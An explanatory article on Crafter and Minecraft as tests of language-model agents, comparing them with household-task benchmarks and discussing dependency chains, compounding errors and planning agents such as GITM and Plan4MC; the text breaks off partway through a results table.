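# Crafter and Minecraft as tests of language-model agents: long-horizon planning and multiple goals

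## What are Crafter and Minecraft, and how does a language model play them?

Crafter and Minecraft are open-world survival games. The player moves through a large world with no prescribed route, gathers materials, makes tools from them and tries to stay alive. Since 2023, researchers have used both games to test agents driven by large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment and acts in it. The games interest researchers because getting the best materials takes many steps, each dependent on earlier ones, and because the player must also deal with hunger, darkness and monsters along the way.

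The Swedish studio Mojang released the full version of Minecraft in 2011. Crafter is a much smaller, simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, written in Python for research. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter to speed up progress towards Minecraft, which was slow to run and too complex for the methods of the time.

### Crafter

A Crafter world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells seen from above, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. An algorithm generates a new, partly random map for each play-through (procedural generation), so an agent gains nothing by memorising a route. The player starts in the middle and sees only a window nine cells wide and seven high, which is 63 of the 4,096 cells. Because the player never sees the whole world at once, which researchers call partial observability, it has to remember where the last lake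 was or which mountain it has already searched.

The player takes one action per time step. There are 17 actions: doing nothing, moving in one of four directions, sleeping, placing one of four things (a stone, a table, a furnace or a sapling), making one of six tools, and a general-purpose action called "do", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. "Do" collects wood from a tree, drinks from water and attacks a zombie. If the player lacks the materials or tool for an action, the action has no effect but still uses up the step.

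The player has four levels, each with a maximum of nine: health, food, water and energy. In the code that Hafner (2021) released with the paper, a waking player loses a point of food every 26 steps, a point of water every 21 and a point of energy every 31. Health falls by a point every 16 steps while food, water or energy is at zero, and otherwise recovers by a point every 26. A player who never drank would therefore die after roughly 340 steps, even without monster attacks. Eating a cow restores six points of food, and each drink restores one point of water. Only sleep restores energy, at about one point every eleven steps.

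Sleeping is dangerous because a zombie takes seven points of health from a sleeping player, compared with two from one that is awake. A day lasts 300 steps and is darkest around step 210, when the player's view shrinks and blurs and more zombies appear on the grass. Before sleeping, a player should therefore find a cave or close itself in with stones. Caves have skeletons that shoot arrows, and stepping into lava kills the player immediately.

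An episode is one play-through, which ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Its length depends heavily on the agent. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, recorded 10,000 episodes of an agent they had trained on a fast reimplementation of the game. The median episode lasted 632 steps, and only five reached the limit. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, used the same reimplementation but penalized death heavily during training, and 69% of their 20,000 episodes reached the limit.

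Both teams used reinforcement learning, the method for which Hafner designed the game. It trains an agent by trial and error: the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In Crafter most of the reward comes from achievements, 22 accomplishments that each earn a point the first time the player manages them in an episode. They fall into four groups:

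- Collecting: wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, a sapling, and a drink of water.
- Placing: a table, a furnace, a stone, and a plant (the sapling, put in the ground).
- Making: a pickaxe and a sword, each in wood, stone and iron.
- Surviving and fighting: eating a cow, eating a ripe plant, waking up after sleep, defeating a zombie, and defeating a skeleton.

Researchers use these 22 achievements to measure how well an agent plays in several ways. The achievements vary widely in difficulty. The player earns the one for waking up by sleeping until its energy is full, which takes few steps early in the game, and an agent that chose its actions at random managed it in 94% of episodes in Hafner's tests. Eating a plant is much harder. Each attempt to take a sapling from grass has a one in ten chance of success. The planted sapling needs more than 300 steps to ripen, it grows only while the player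 stays within 17 cells of it, and a cow or a monster standing next to it destroys it. The human experts Hafner recorded had several hours of practice, and they ate a ripe plant in 8 games out of 100 and collected a diamond in 12.

The diamond comes at the end of Crafter's tech tree, the order in which tools and materials become available. The quantities below come from the game's configuration file.

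| Step | What the player must already have | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | nothing | nothing |
| Place a table | wood | 2 wood |
| Make a wood pickaxe | a table nearby | 1 wood |
| Collect stone and coal | a wood pickaxe | nothing |
| Make a stone pickaxe | a table nearby | 1 wood, 1 stone |
| Collect iron | a stone pickaxe | nothing |
| Place a furnace | stone | 4 stone |
| Make an iron pickaxe | a table and a furnace nearby | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron |
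| Collect a diamond | an iron pickaxe | nothing |

A diamond therefore requires at least five wood, five stone, one coal and one iron. The three swords use the same materials as the matching pickaxes and unlock nothing further in the tree, but they shorten fights. Killing a zombie takes five blows with bare hands and one with an iron sword. The table and furnace needed for the iron pickaxe count as "nearby" only if both are among the eight cells around the player. A player who finds iron far from its first table has to walk back or use more wood and stone to build a second table and furnace.

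Published accounts of these amounts differ. The action table in Hafner's paper lists the materials but not the quantities. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a set of six games for testing language models, gives eight stones for the furnace, which is the Minecraft recipe. Crafter's code requires four.

### Minecraft

Minecraft has a similar basic structure to Crafter but is much larger. Its world is three-dimensional, practically endless and made of cubic blocks that the player can dig out, carry and place elsewhere. Like Crafter's world, it is procedurally generated. The player normally sees it in first person, so most of it is hidden behind hills or underground. The game sets no goal. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classes both games as sandbox games, in which players choose their own objectives.

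In Minecraft's ordinary survival mode, the player must manage health and hunger, but not thirst, and monsters come out in the dark. Death is milder than in Crafter because the player reappears at a starting point and keeps playing, though it drops whatever it was carrying where it died. Minecraft has no built-in end to a play-through, so researchers who use it as a test must define an episode, usually by setting a time limit or a target item.

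The player progresses by making better tools, first from wood, then stone, iron and diamond. The player breaks a tree by hand for logs, turns the logs into planks, and turns the planks into sticks and a crafting table. Three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. Three cobblestones and two more sticks make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. To use the ore, the player must build a furnace from eight cobblestones and smelt the ore into ingots with a fuel such as coal. Three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamonds needed for diamond tools.

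Minecraft and Crafter have similar technology trees, but reaching a diamond takes far more steps in Minecraft. Park and colleagues count eleven kinds of item that a player needs before a first diamond in Minecraft, and nine in Crafter. Reaching the diamond takes a median of 23,975 steps in Minecraft, or about twenty minutes at twenty steps a second. The expert agent that Park and colleagues trained for Crafter took 712 steps.

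Minecraft also has an optional ending, which is to defeat a boss monster called the Ender Dragon. Many players never look for it, and those who kill it can keep playing. The dragon lives in a separate region called the End. To get there, the player has to build a portal to another region, the Nether, and fight creatures called blazes for a material that becomes blaze powder. The player also needs ender pearls, which come from a different monster. The player then has to find an underground portal to the End and open it with eyes made from the powder and pearls. Researchers sometimes split this sequence into separate stages. In one stage of *EviCraft* (2026), the agent starts with a bow and 64 arrows and has to get blaze powder. In the next, it starts with 24 blaze powder and 24 ender pearls and only has to open the portal.

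### One turn of a language-model agent

Every agent runs the same loop. The game produces an observation, the model reads it and decides what to do, software turns the decision into an action, and the action changes the game, which produces the next observation. Hu and colleagues add memory to this description, since a model has no record of earlier steps unless the agent's software stores them and includes them in the model's input.

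Crafter was designed to show the game as a small color image. Most language models in 2023 could not take images as input, so Wu and colleagues used a text wrapper, which is software that turns the state of the game into a written description. In their example, the player has just moved west. The description lists water five steps to the south-west, grass one step to the west and sand four steps to the south-west. It also includes what the player is facing (grass), the levels of health, food, drink and energy (all nine out of nine) and the inventory (empty).

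The agent's software then assembles the complete text that goes to the model, called a prompt. It includes the new observation, a short record of the last five steps, the list of available actions and a manual of the game. The manual, which an earlier project had extracted from the source text of Hafner's paper, gives the prerequisites of every achievement, such as a stone pickaxe for collecting iron, but not the amounts of material needed. GPT-4, the strongest model that Wu and colleagues tested, consistently tried to build a table with one piece of wood, failed, and then succeeded with two.

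The software then asks the model two questions. The first is "What is the next action to take, let's think step by step", which the model answers in ordinary prose. Given the observation above, a sensible answer would be that making any tool starts with wood and no tree is in view, so the player should walk on and look for one. Trying the grass for a sapling would also be reasonable. The second question asks the model to pick the best action from the list and write its exact name. If the reply is "Move East", the software sends Crafter the number for that action, which is 2. Crafter then advances by one step: the player moves if the ground is clear, the animals and monsters take their turns, and one of the player's levels may drop. The software describes the result to the model and asks the two questions again. Crafter waits for each action, so the model can think for a minute without the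 game moving on.

*AgentKit* (2024), a framework for organising a model's reasoning, uses one variant of the wrapper. Its description covers the four blocks next to the player, the two nearest objects of each kind in view, the player's levels and the achievements still to do. BALROG, a later collection of games for testing language models, uses the original version, according to its *Crafter* page.

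With two questions per step and up to 10,000 steps, a single episode can take 20,000 calls to the model. To reduce this number, *AgentKit* lets the model choose how many times to repeat an action, so it can walk east six times on one decision. This cut the cost by about a third on average, but the model cannot reconsider if a zombie appears on the third step.

### Actions, code, or keyboard and mouse

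The agent described above picks one action at a time from a short fixed list, the software sends it to the game, and the model receives a new observation. This suits Crafter, where a single action is a meaningful step. In Minecraft, walking to a tree takes many small movements, so Wu and colleagues gave the model only four directions to choose from and had a hand-written program do the walking. Such a program is a controller, the component that turns a choice into individual movements or key presses.

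With a code interface, the model writes a short program that calls ready-made functions. The functions handle details such as where to look and when to click. One example, from a collection on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, makes a furnace in four lines. It works out a position next to the player, places a crafting table there, crafts one furnace, and reports this in the game's chat. Some agents call such functions one at a time instead of writing programs. The functions range from simple ones, such as moving to a place or mining a block, to routines that automate whole stretches of survival play.

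The remaining option is to have the agent play as a human does, seeing screenshots and using a keyboard and mouse. The model has to recognise a tree in the picture, turn towards it, walk up to it and hold down the mouse button until the block breaks. *LiveCraft* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark whose main line of tasks ends with the Ender Dragon, tests the same models with screenshots, with basic functions and with the larger routines, and their results differ greatly depending on which they use. In its real-time settings, unlike in Crafter, the game keeps running while the model decides what to do.

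## Why use these games rather than short tasks in simulated homes?

Before turning to Crafter and Minecraft, researchers tested language models as planners mostly on household chores. The model received a request, such as fetching a drink or heating food, and a robot or simulated character carried out its plan. These chores were short and usually had a single goal. The main argument for moving to open-world games was that they run much longer and present several goals at once. Other researchers have since built household tests with the same properties.

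### Household tests before 2023

For *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to describe everyday activities and then write each one as a program for a simulated character. The 2,821 programs average 11.6 steps. Their example for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down, and watch.

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, to write the steps for 88 of these tasks. The prompt contained only the task's name and one finished plan for another task. The plans often looked sensible, but the simulator could run only 18% of them, partly because the models described actions in words it did not accept. Huang and colleagues then replaced each step with the closest permitted action while the model was still writing, and chose an example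 plan from a more similar task. The simulator could then run 79% of the plans, though human judges rated fewer of them as correct than before.

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses 120 simulated rooms and seven types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a lamp. The agent sees the room through a camera and chooses among 13 actions: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects, and one for stopping. A planning program with full knowledge of the room produced the example solutions, which average 50 steps and 7.5 subgoals per task. An attempt ends after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions.

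One ALFRED request is "Put a hot potato slice on the counter". It does not mention a knife, but the agent needs one. It has to walk to the knife, pick it up, walk to the potato, slice it, and put the knife down to free its hand. Then it picks up a slice, carries it to the microwave, heats it, carries it to the counter and puts it down. Some of these subgoals take several actions, such as heating, which includes opening the microwave door, putting the slice in, closing the door and switching the microwave on. At the end, the software checks four conditions: the agent has sliced a potato, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that puts a cold slice on the counter gets half credit.

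*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned six of ALFRED's seven task types into text games. The agent reads a description of the room and types commands, each of which can replace many movements. For example, "go to" crosses the room, and "heat" does everything at the microwave. ALFWorld leaves out tasks that need slicing, so the potato stays whole and the job has six subgoals: find the potato, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the potato, find the counter and put the potato there. Training episodes had a limit of 50 commands. Researchers first used both ALFRED and ALFWorld to test smaller, specially trained networks, and started running large language models on them in 2022.

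In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used a language model to choose the actions of a real robot in an office kitchen. Their method, SayCan, starts from a fixed list of skills the robot has already learned, such as "find a sponge". The language model estimates how useful each skill would be for the request, and a second component estimates how likely the skill is to work at that moment. The robot performs the skill with the highest product of the two estimates and repeats the process until the model chooses "done".

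Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in seven groups, which needed from one skill to more than ten in a row. In a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74%. For the 15 instructions in the group with the longest plans, these figures were 73% and 47%. Most failures in that group happened because the model stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. So plan length was already a problem at around ten skills.

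### What the games add

Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) introduced *SPRING*, an agent in which GPT-4 plays Crafter with the help of the game's research paper. They named two things that make open-world games harder to plan for than household tasks. The first is the long horizon, meaning the number of actions between the start of a task and its completion, which they noted can easily exceed 200 in a successful game of Crafter. The second is that a player can pursue several goals in parallel and often has to decide which matters most.

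Two hundred steps is a modest figure, since the trained agent of Park and colleagues needed 712 to reach a diamond. Step counts are hard to compare, though, because a step in Crafter moves the player one cell, while a single ALFWorld command or SayCan skill can cross a room. ALFRED is the fairer comparison because its agents also move a little at a time. Its tasks average 50 steps, about a fourteenth of the 712 needed for a Crafter diamond. Crafter also has deeper dependencies. Wu and colleagues count seven levels in its tech tree, while the potato task requires fetching only one tool before slicing.

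Some household tasks also contain parallel goals. One ALFRED task type asks the agent to put two objects of the same kind in one place, such as two pillows on a sofa. The order hardly matters because nothing gets worse while the agent fetches the second pillow. In Crafter, the player could collect wood, look for water or plant a sapling next, but its food and water levels fall whichever it chooses, so a poor choice can make it lose the game.

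Crafter's changing maps also add difficulty, because agents often do worse in unfamiliar places. ALFRED has a fixed set of rooms, and Shridhar and colleagues kept some of them out of training to measure this effect. Their best agent completed 4.0% of tasks in rooms used in training and 0.4% in the others.

The games are also dangerous. A Crafter player who stands still will die of thirst or be killed by a zombie, whereas an ALFRED agent that stands still loses only time. An ALFRED agent can still ruin its task by acting, for example by slicing the only apple in the room when the request was to put a clean apple in the fridge.

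Finally, the games require an agent to work out many more unstated steps. The potato request leaves out the knife, but ALFRED also supplies written step-by-step instructions that researchers can give to the agent. A player who wants a diamond has to know or find out about the table, the furnace and three pickaxes. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Minecraft with instructions that left out necessary steps, such as making a tool before mining. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 78% of single-goal tasks and 24% of tasks that linked two to four goals. Part of this drop comes from length alone, since a task with four goals gives an agent more chances to fail. The model still reached 55% of the intermediate milestones in the linked tasks.

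| | Household tests before 2023 | Crafter and Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 5 to 12 commands, or about 50 small movements | about 700 steps to a Crafter diamond, about 24,000 to a Minecraft diamond |
| Limit per attempt | 50 commands (ALFWorld), 1,000 steps (ALFRED) | 10,000 steps (Crafter); the tester chooses (Minecraft) |
| Goals | usually one request | many, with no fixed order for some |
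| Place | a fixed set of rooms | a newly generated world |
| Threats | none | hunger, monsters, lava, and in Crafter also thirst |
| Prerequisites | few, sometimes spelled out | many, usually unstated |
| Who judges success | software (ALFRED, ALFWorld) or people (SayCan, the VirtualHome plans) | software |

### Practical reasons

Games are also convenient for testing, mainly because the software can keep score. For SayCan, three people watched each run, and Ahn and colleagues counted it as a success if two of them agreed. Huang and colleagues also paid people to judge plans, and they tried an automatic measure that compared each plan with one a person had written for the same task. But plans that different people wrote for the same task never overlapped by more than 49%, so the measure would give many good plans low scores. Crafter's software records which achievements the player has earned.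 ALFRED can also be scored automatically because its goals are precise states of the room, so automatic scoring depends on well-defined goals and does not require a game.

Researchers can repeat game episodes safely and with little computing. A robot in a real kitchen works in real time and can break things, while a Crafter episode needs only a small program. Simulated homes are also safe, but they need more computing to draw the rooms and calculate how objects move. Shridhar and colleagues found that agents trained about seven times faster in ALFWorld's text version than in the rendered rooms. This difference matters less with language models, because most of the computing in an episode goes to the thousands of calls to the model.

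Crafter also gives finer partial credit. An ALFRED task has 2.55 conditions on average, so there are usually only a few possible scores on each task. In Crafter, even a random player earns some of the 22 achievements, so the game can separate weak agents from very weak ones. Human players are a useful reference point in both, but Crafter leaves more room above them. Human experts earn an average reward of 14.3 per episode in Crafter and reach 50.5% on its other main measure, a score that favors succeeding at many different achievements. In ALFRED, people completed 91% of the 100 tasks they tried.

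Wu and colleagues gave another reason in *SmartPlay*. A model may have seen a published test's questions and answers during training, which inflates its result. This is less likely with a game that generates a new world each time, but the new world does not hide the rules, and a model may have read a great deal about Minecraft.

### From reinforcement learning to language models

These games were popular with researchers before language models could play them. In 2019, William Guss and colleagues released MineRL, a large collection of recorded human play in Minecraft, with a competition to train an agent to obtain a diamond with limited practice. Crafter followed in 2021. Both were meant for reinforcement learning researchers, whose agents usually start without knowing what a tree or a pickaxe is for and need a great deal of trial and error to find out.

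MineDojo, from Linxi Fan and colleagues in 2022, offers thousands of Minecraft tasks described in ordinary language and a large collection of videos, wiki pages and forum discussions about the game. An agent could now get its goals, and much of the knowledge it needed, from text.

*SmartPlay* (2023) tests language models without training them on the games. Its six games are Crafter, a Minecraft task, a choice between two slot machines, rock-paper-scissors, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and Messenger, in which the player delivers a message while avoiding an enemy. Wu and colleagues rated each game on nine abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and learning from mistakes, and described Crafter as the most comprehensive.

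The models also fell furthest behind people on Crafter. Two versions of GPT-4 reached 83% and 90% of the human result on the Tower of Hanoi, but only 26% and 32% on Crafter. No other model exceeded 7% on Crafter. *SmartPlay* uses its own score for the game, which counts the achievements unlocked so far at every step and adds up these counts over the episode. An agent therefore scores higher by earning achievements early and staying alive afterwards, so the 26% does not mean that GPT-4 earned a quarter as many achievements as a person.

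### Are household tests always short?

The contrast that Wu and colleagues drew in the SPRING paper fits the household tests used for language-model planners at the time, but not all household tests, even those of 2021. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) reports that its 100 simulated chores take 300 to 20,000 steps. In its comparison with other tests of agents in simulated surroundings, most of the others take under 100 steps or between 100 and 1,000.

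Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, extended the set to 1,000 activities after asking 1,461 people what they would like robots to do for them. Each activity involves 3 to 47 objects, compared with two in ALFRED. The tasks take minutes of continuous work. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a 2025 contest on 50 of these activities, gives an average of 6.6 minutes per task and about 14 for the longest. For the 2026 contest, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, report 20,000 human demonstrations totalling about 1,950 hours, or just under six minutes each. *MOST* (2026) adds three kitchen tasks of about four minutes, including preparing breakfast. These chores are still shorter than getting a first Minecraft diamond, which takes about twenty minutes, but the difference is no longer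 a factor of a hundred.

Step counts make the chores look longer than they are. The 2026 demonstrations have about 10,500 video frames each, but many of those frames can belong to one arm movement, so a task with thousands of frames may contain only a few decisions.

LongAct, from *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is a better match for the games. Its 300 tasks take place in simulated houses with several rooms, and each combines nine goals on average. One of them is to set up a study by putting a laptop and a mug of writing utensils on the desk, bringing coffee and turning on the lamp. Some goals depend on others and some can be done in any order, so Zhu and colleagues' agent starts by drawing up a dependency graph, a diagram of which goals have to come first. Human testers needed about 430 actions per task according to the paper's table, although its text says more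 than 500. The agents usually needed around 2,000, with a limit of 16,000.

With GPT-5, a model from 2025, the agent achieved 59% of the goals and completed 16% of the tasks in full, compared with 93% and 67% for people. The software around the model made a large difference. Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller model, achieved 6% of the goals on its own and 51% as part of the agent.

So household tests can be designed with long horizons and parallel goals, and game tasks can lack both. The Minecraft task in *SmartPlay*, for example, only requires the model to find a certain type of landscape within 200 steps. Short household tests are also still in use. *AgentSpec* (2026) runs agents on seven ALFRED tasks, such as placing a bat on a bed, with a limit of 200 steps. In *WorldLines*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) write that such tests often remain short and rarely check whether an agent can use what it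 learned long before. Their test builds long household histories of conversations and changes to objects and devices, which the agent must use to plan.

Homes still differ from games in some ways. The agent never gets hungry or faces an attack in any of these household tests, and physical handling is a larger part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their activities partly to their length and partly to the complex movements they require. Language models have begun to overcome the problem of physical handling. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 of the 100 tasks, where it earned an average of 0.64 out of 1, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. A neural network that they had trained on the demonstrations earned 0.11. They chose those 14 tasks because Astra had already done better on them in trials, so the gap is weak evidence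 about the other 86.

LongAct removes most of the physical difficulty by letting software handle the robot's fine movements and label the objects in view. Even so, when Zhu and colleagues had a language model sort the failures, 46% were errors in carrying out an action, 28% were planning errors and 26% were errors of perception or memory. In Crafter, drinking from a lake or mining a stone takes one action, so a player that dies of thirst next to water probably died because of a bad decision.

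## Why are long chains of dependent steps hard for an agent?

In Crafter, a player who wants an iron pickaxe must first collect four materials, place a table and a furnace, and make two simpler pickaxes. Most of these steps fail if the player tries them too early. A dependency graph of the task has an arrow from each prerequisite to what it makes possible. For example, an arrow runs from the wood pickaxe to stone because a player needs that pickaxe to mine stone. The arrows never form a loop, so at least one order puts every prerequisite before the goals that depend on it.

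In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw up a graph of Crafter's goals and their prerequisites from Hafner's paper and part of the game's code. The graph distinguishes goals that need all of their prerequisites from goals that need any one of them. In the graph, a wood sword needs both wood and a table, while defeating a zombie needs either a wood sword or a stone sword. A player can actually kill a zombie with bare hands, so the swords are useful preparation rather than true prerequisites.

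### Length and depth

A task's length is the number of actions it takes, and its depth is the number of prerequisites behind the goal. Eating a ripe plant in Crafter is long but shallow, because most of the task is waiting for the sapling to ripen. Collecting iron is deeper but usually shorter. Park and colleagues measured length and depth for wood, stone, iron and diamond. Their step counts are medians, from human play in Minecraft and from their trained agent in Crafter.

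| Material | Items needed first, Crafter | Steps, Crafter | Items needed first, Minecraft | Steps, Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 | 9 | 0 | 280 |
| Stone | 3 | 32 | 5 | 2,050 |
| Iron | 5 | 111 | 7 | 6,540 |
| Diamond | 9 | 712 | 11 | 23,975 |

Crafter and Minecraft have almost equally deep chains of prerequisites, but Minecraft takes 30 to 65 times as many steps. Park and colleagues therefore argue that Crafter keeps most of Minecraft's planning problem and removes much of the work of seeing and moving.

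A long task gives the agent more time to starve, meet a monster or lose track of what it was doing. Depth causes a different problem, because one missing item blocks everything that depends on it, however well the agent does the rest.

### Working backwards from an iron pickaxe

The simplest way to plan a deep task is to start at the goal and ask what it needs, then ask the same about each answer. An iron pickaxe uses one wood, one coal and one iron, and the player must stand near a table and a furnace. Iron requires a stone pickaxe, which uses one wood and one stone. The furnace uses four stones. Coal and stone both require a wood pickaxe, which uses one wood, and every pickaxe requires the table, which uses two. Wood requires nothing, so the questions stop there. Adding up the amounts gives five wood, five stone, one coal and one iron. Read forwards, the plan looks like this:

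| Step | Action | Materials left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect 5 wood | 5 wood |
| 2 | Place a table | 3 wood |
| 3 | Make a wood pickaxe | 2 wood |
| 4 | Mine 5 stone and 1 coal | 2 wood, 5 stone, 1 coal |
| 5 | Return to the table and make a stone pickaxe | 1 wood, 4 stone, 1 coal |
| 6 | Mine 1 iron | 1 wood, 4 stone, 1 coal, 1 iron |
| 7 | Return to the table and place a furnace beside it | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron |
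| 8 | Make an iron pickaxe | none |

The plan contains only 17 actions apart from walking. Park and colleagues' trained agent took 111 steps just to reach iron, so an agent spends most of a real game walking, searching and staying alive.

The amounts matter as much as the order. A player who collects exactly five wood and makes a wood sword on the way will be one short at step 8. A player who uses their only piece of iron on a sword has to find another before making the pickaxe. The manual in *SmartPlay* leaves out the amounts, as do the lists of prerequisites in *AgentKit* and in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023). The instructions that *BALROG* (2024) gives to language models name the materials for each tool, but not for the table or furnace.

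The amounts also differ between versions of the game. *Mars* (2024), a version of Crafter with altered rules, lists the original settings, which match the figures above. In Craftax, an extended version, a furnace requires one stone, according to the rules in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026). An agent that relied on the Crafter recipe there would mine three more stones than it needed.

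The graph leaves some of the order open. The player can mine coal at any time after making the wood pickaxe and before making the iron one, and can place the furnace as soon as it has four stones to spare. *Thinking with Patterns* (2026) removes this freedom by requiring the agent to earn 14 achievements in a prescribed order, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Its version of Crafter has no monsters, hunger or darkness, and each map holds 9 trees, 8 stones, 3 coal, 3 iron and 1 diamond. By the recipes above, the 14 achievements use 8 wood, 7 stone, 2 coal and 2 iron, so the agent can waste only one of each of these materials.

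Human players also reach the later steps of this chain less often. In the 100 expert games that Hafner recorded, players always mined stone, but they made a stone pickaxe in 78 games, collected iron in 53, made an iron pickaxe in 26 and found a diamond in 12. The largest proportional drops come after iron. Players built a furnace in only 32 games, although it takes just four common stones. Some players may have been pursuing other achievements, so the figures show how far they got, not how often they tried and failed.

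### How errors compound

An agent can know the steps in a chain and still fail to complete it. In a test reported in *Mars*, GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's world. Yet an agent that reasoned before each action earned an average reward of 7.9 with the game's rules in its prompt and 7.7 without them, about half of what Hafner's human experts earned.

Long chains are hard partly because the risk of failure compounds with each step. If an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the task, its chance of completing a ten-step task is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 20-step task, it is about 36%. At 99% per step, the agent completes the ten-step task about 90% of the time, so a small gain in reliability per step makes a large difference over a long chain.

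Both assumptions are strict. If the agent notices a failed step and can try once more with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the ten-step task about 97.5% of the time. Repair of this kind needs several things to be true:

- The agent has to notice the failure. An action in Crafter that lacks its materials does nothing, and the agent only learns this by checking what it is carrying.
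- The game has to allow another attempt. A player that walks into lava has no second try, and a player that has wasted its only iron must find more.
- There has to be time left.
- The agent has to do something different if its belief was wrong. Repeating an attempt to build a table with one piece of wood will fail every time.

Failures at different steps are often not independent. An agent that cannot recognise trees will fail at every step that involves wood but may do everything else correctly. When failures cluster in the same games like this, the agent completes more tasks than multiplying the success rates of the individual steps would predict.

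### Breaking a goal down by recipe

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost in the Minecraft*, built an agent called GITM that automates the backward reasoning for Minecraft and adds a way to repair mistakes. It uses GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and works as follows:

1. The software takes a goal, such as one wooden pickaxe, and looks up the matching recipe and passages from a Minecraft wiki.
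2. The model fills in a short form with the item, the quantity, the materials, the tool and useful notes, such as the depth at which an ore is common.
3. The software treats each material and tool as a new goal and repeats the process until it reaches goals with no prerequisites. This produces a tree of subgoals.
4. The agent works through the tree from the bottom up, so that the materials and tools for each subgoal are ready when it gets there.
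5. For each subgoal, the model writes a list of actions from a fixed menu of nine, including exploring, approaching, mining and crafting. Hand-written scripts carry them out.
6. If an action fails, the software reports the reason and the model rewrites the plan from that point.
7. The software stores the action lists that worked. After five successes at a subgoal, the model condenses them into one reference plan for later attempts.

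GITM obtained all 262 items that Zhu and colleagues counted in the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary region. Three earlier agents had together obtained 78. An item counted if the agent got it even once in up to 200 games, with no time limit. The agent made a stone pickaxe in every game and got a diamond in 70%, but got an enchanting table in only 4% and an enchanted book in 3%. Before the test, it had practised the subgoals one at a time, with the necessary materials and tools supplied.

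The agent also had an easier view of the game than a human player. Instead of the screen image, its scripts received its location, health and inventory, a scan of the surroundings by virtual laser rays, and a map of the blocks within ten units for finding a path. Zhu and colleagues say that they prevented the agent from seeing through solid rock, but they also raised the speed at which it broke blocks. Their result is therefore good evidence about planning but little evidence about whether an agent could recognise a tree or aim at it.

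To test which parts of the design mattered, each version of the agent played 40 games, with ten minutes of game time in each to get a diamond. Each row below adds one part to the version in the row above.

| Version | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model plans the whole task at once | 57.5% | 32.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| + subgoal tree | 90% | 90% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
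| + reports of failures and current state | 97.5% | 95% | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| + recipes and wiki text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| + stored plans | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

The subgoal tree accounts for most of the gain on the stone pickaxe, but the agent never got a diamond with the tree alone. It also had to repair its mistakes, and adding the wiki text and stored plans then multiplied its success rate. The best earlier agent, VPT, got a diamond in 20% of games with twice the time. VPT played from the screen image with mouse and keyboard, so the newer agent's lead comes from its easier interface as well as better planning.

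### Searching a graph of skills

GITM queries the language model throughout the game, whereas Plan4MC (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*) queries it only once, before play begins. ChatGPT writes an entry for every skill in the game, listing what the skill uses up, what must be present and what it produces. Crafting a stone pickaxe, for example, uses up three cobblestones and two sticks and needs a crafting table nearby, which is not used up. Together the entries form a dependency graph with quantities on the arrows.

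During play, an ordinary search program plans by starting at the goal and comparing its requirements with what the player has. If the player has two sticks but no cobblestone, the program traces cobblestone back to the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it, and continues until it reaches a skill the player can carry out now. It adds that skill to the plan, updates its list of what the player would then have, and returns to the remaining requirements. The agent carries out one skill, checks its actual inventory, and searches again.

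The search program cannot skip a prerequisite that is in the graph. But if ChatGPT got a recipe wrong, the program will repeat the mistake in every plan that uses it, and Yuan and colleagues do not resolve how to correct such errors.

Crafting takes a single command, but small neural networks carry out the other skills, and Yuan and colleagues trained these by trial and error. In tests, the skills for handling objects succeeded between 16% and 77% of the time. Their most demanding example, making an iron pickaxe from bare hands, used 16 different skills and an initial plan of 117 steps. A chain of that length would be hopeless at those rates without repair, and the experiments bear this out. Yuan and colleagues ran 30 games on each of 40 tasks, in four groups of ten:

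| Planner | Cutting trees | Mining stone | Mining ore | Animals and monsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, repeated after every skill | 42% | 29% | 27% | 32% |
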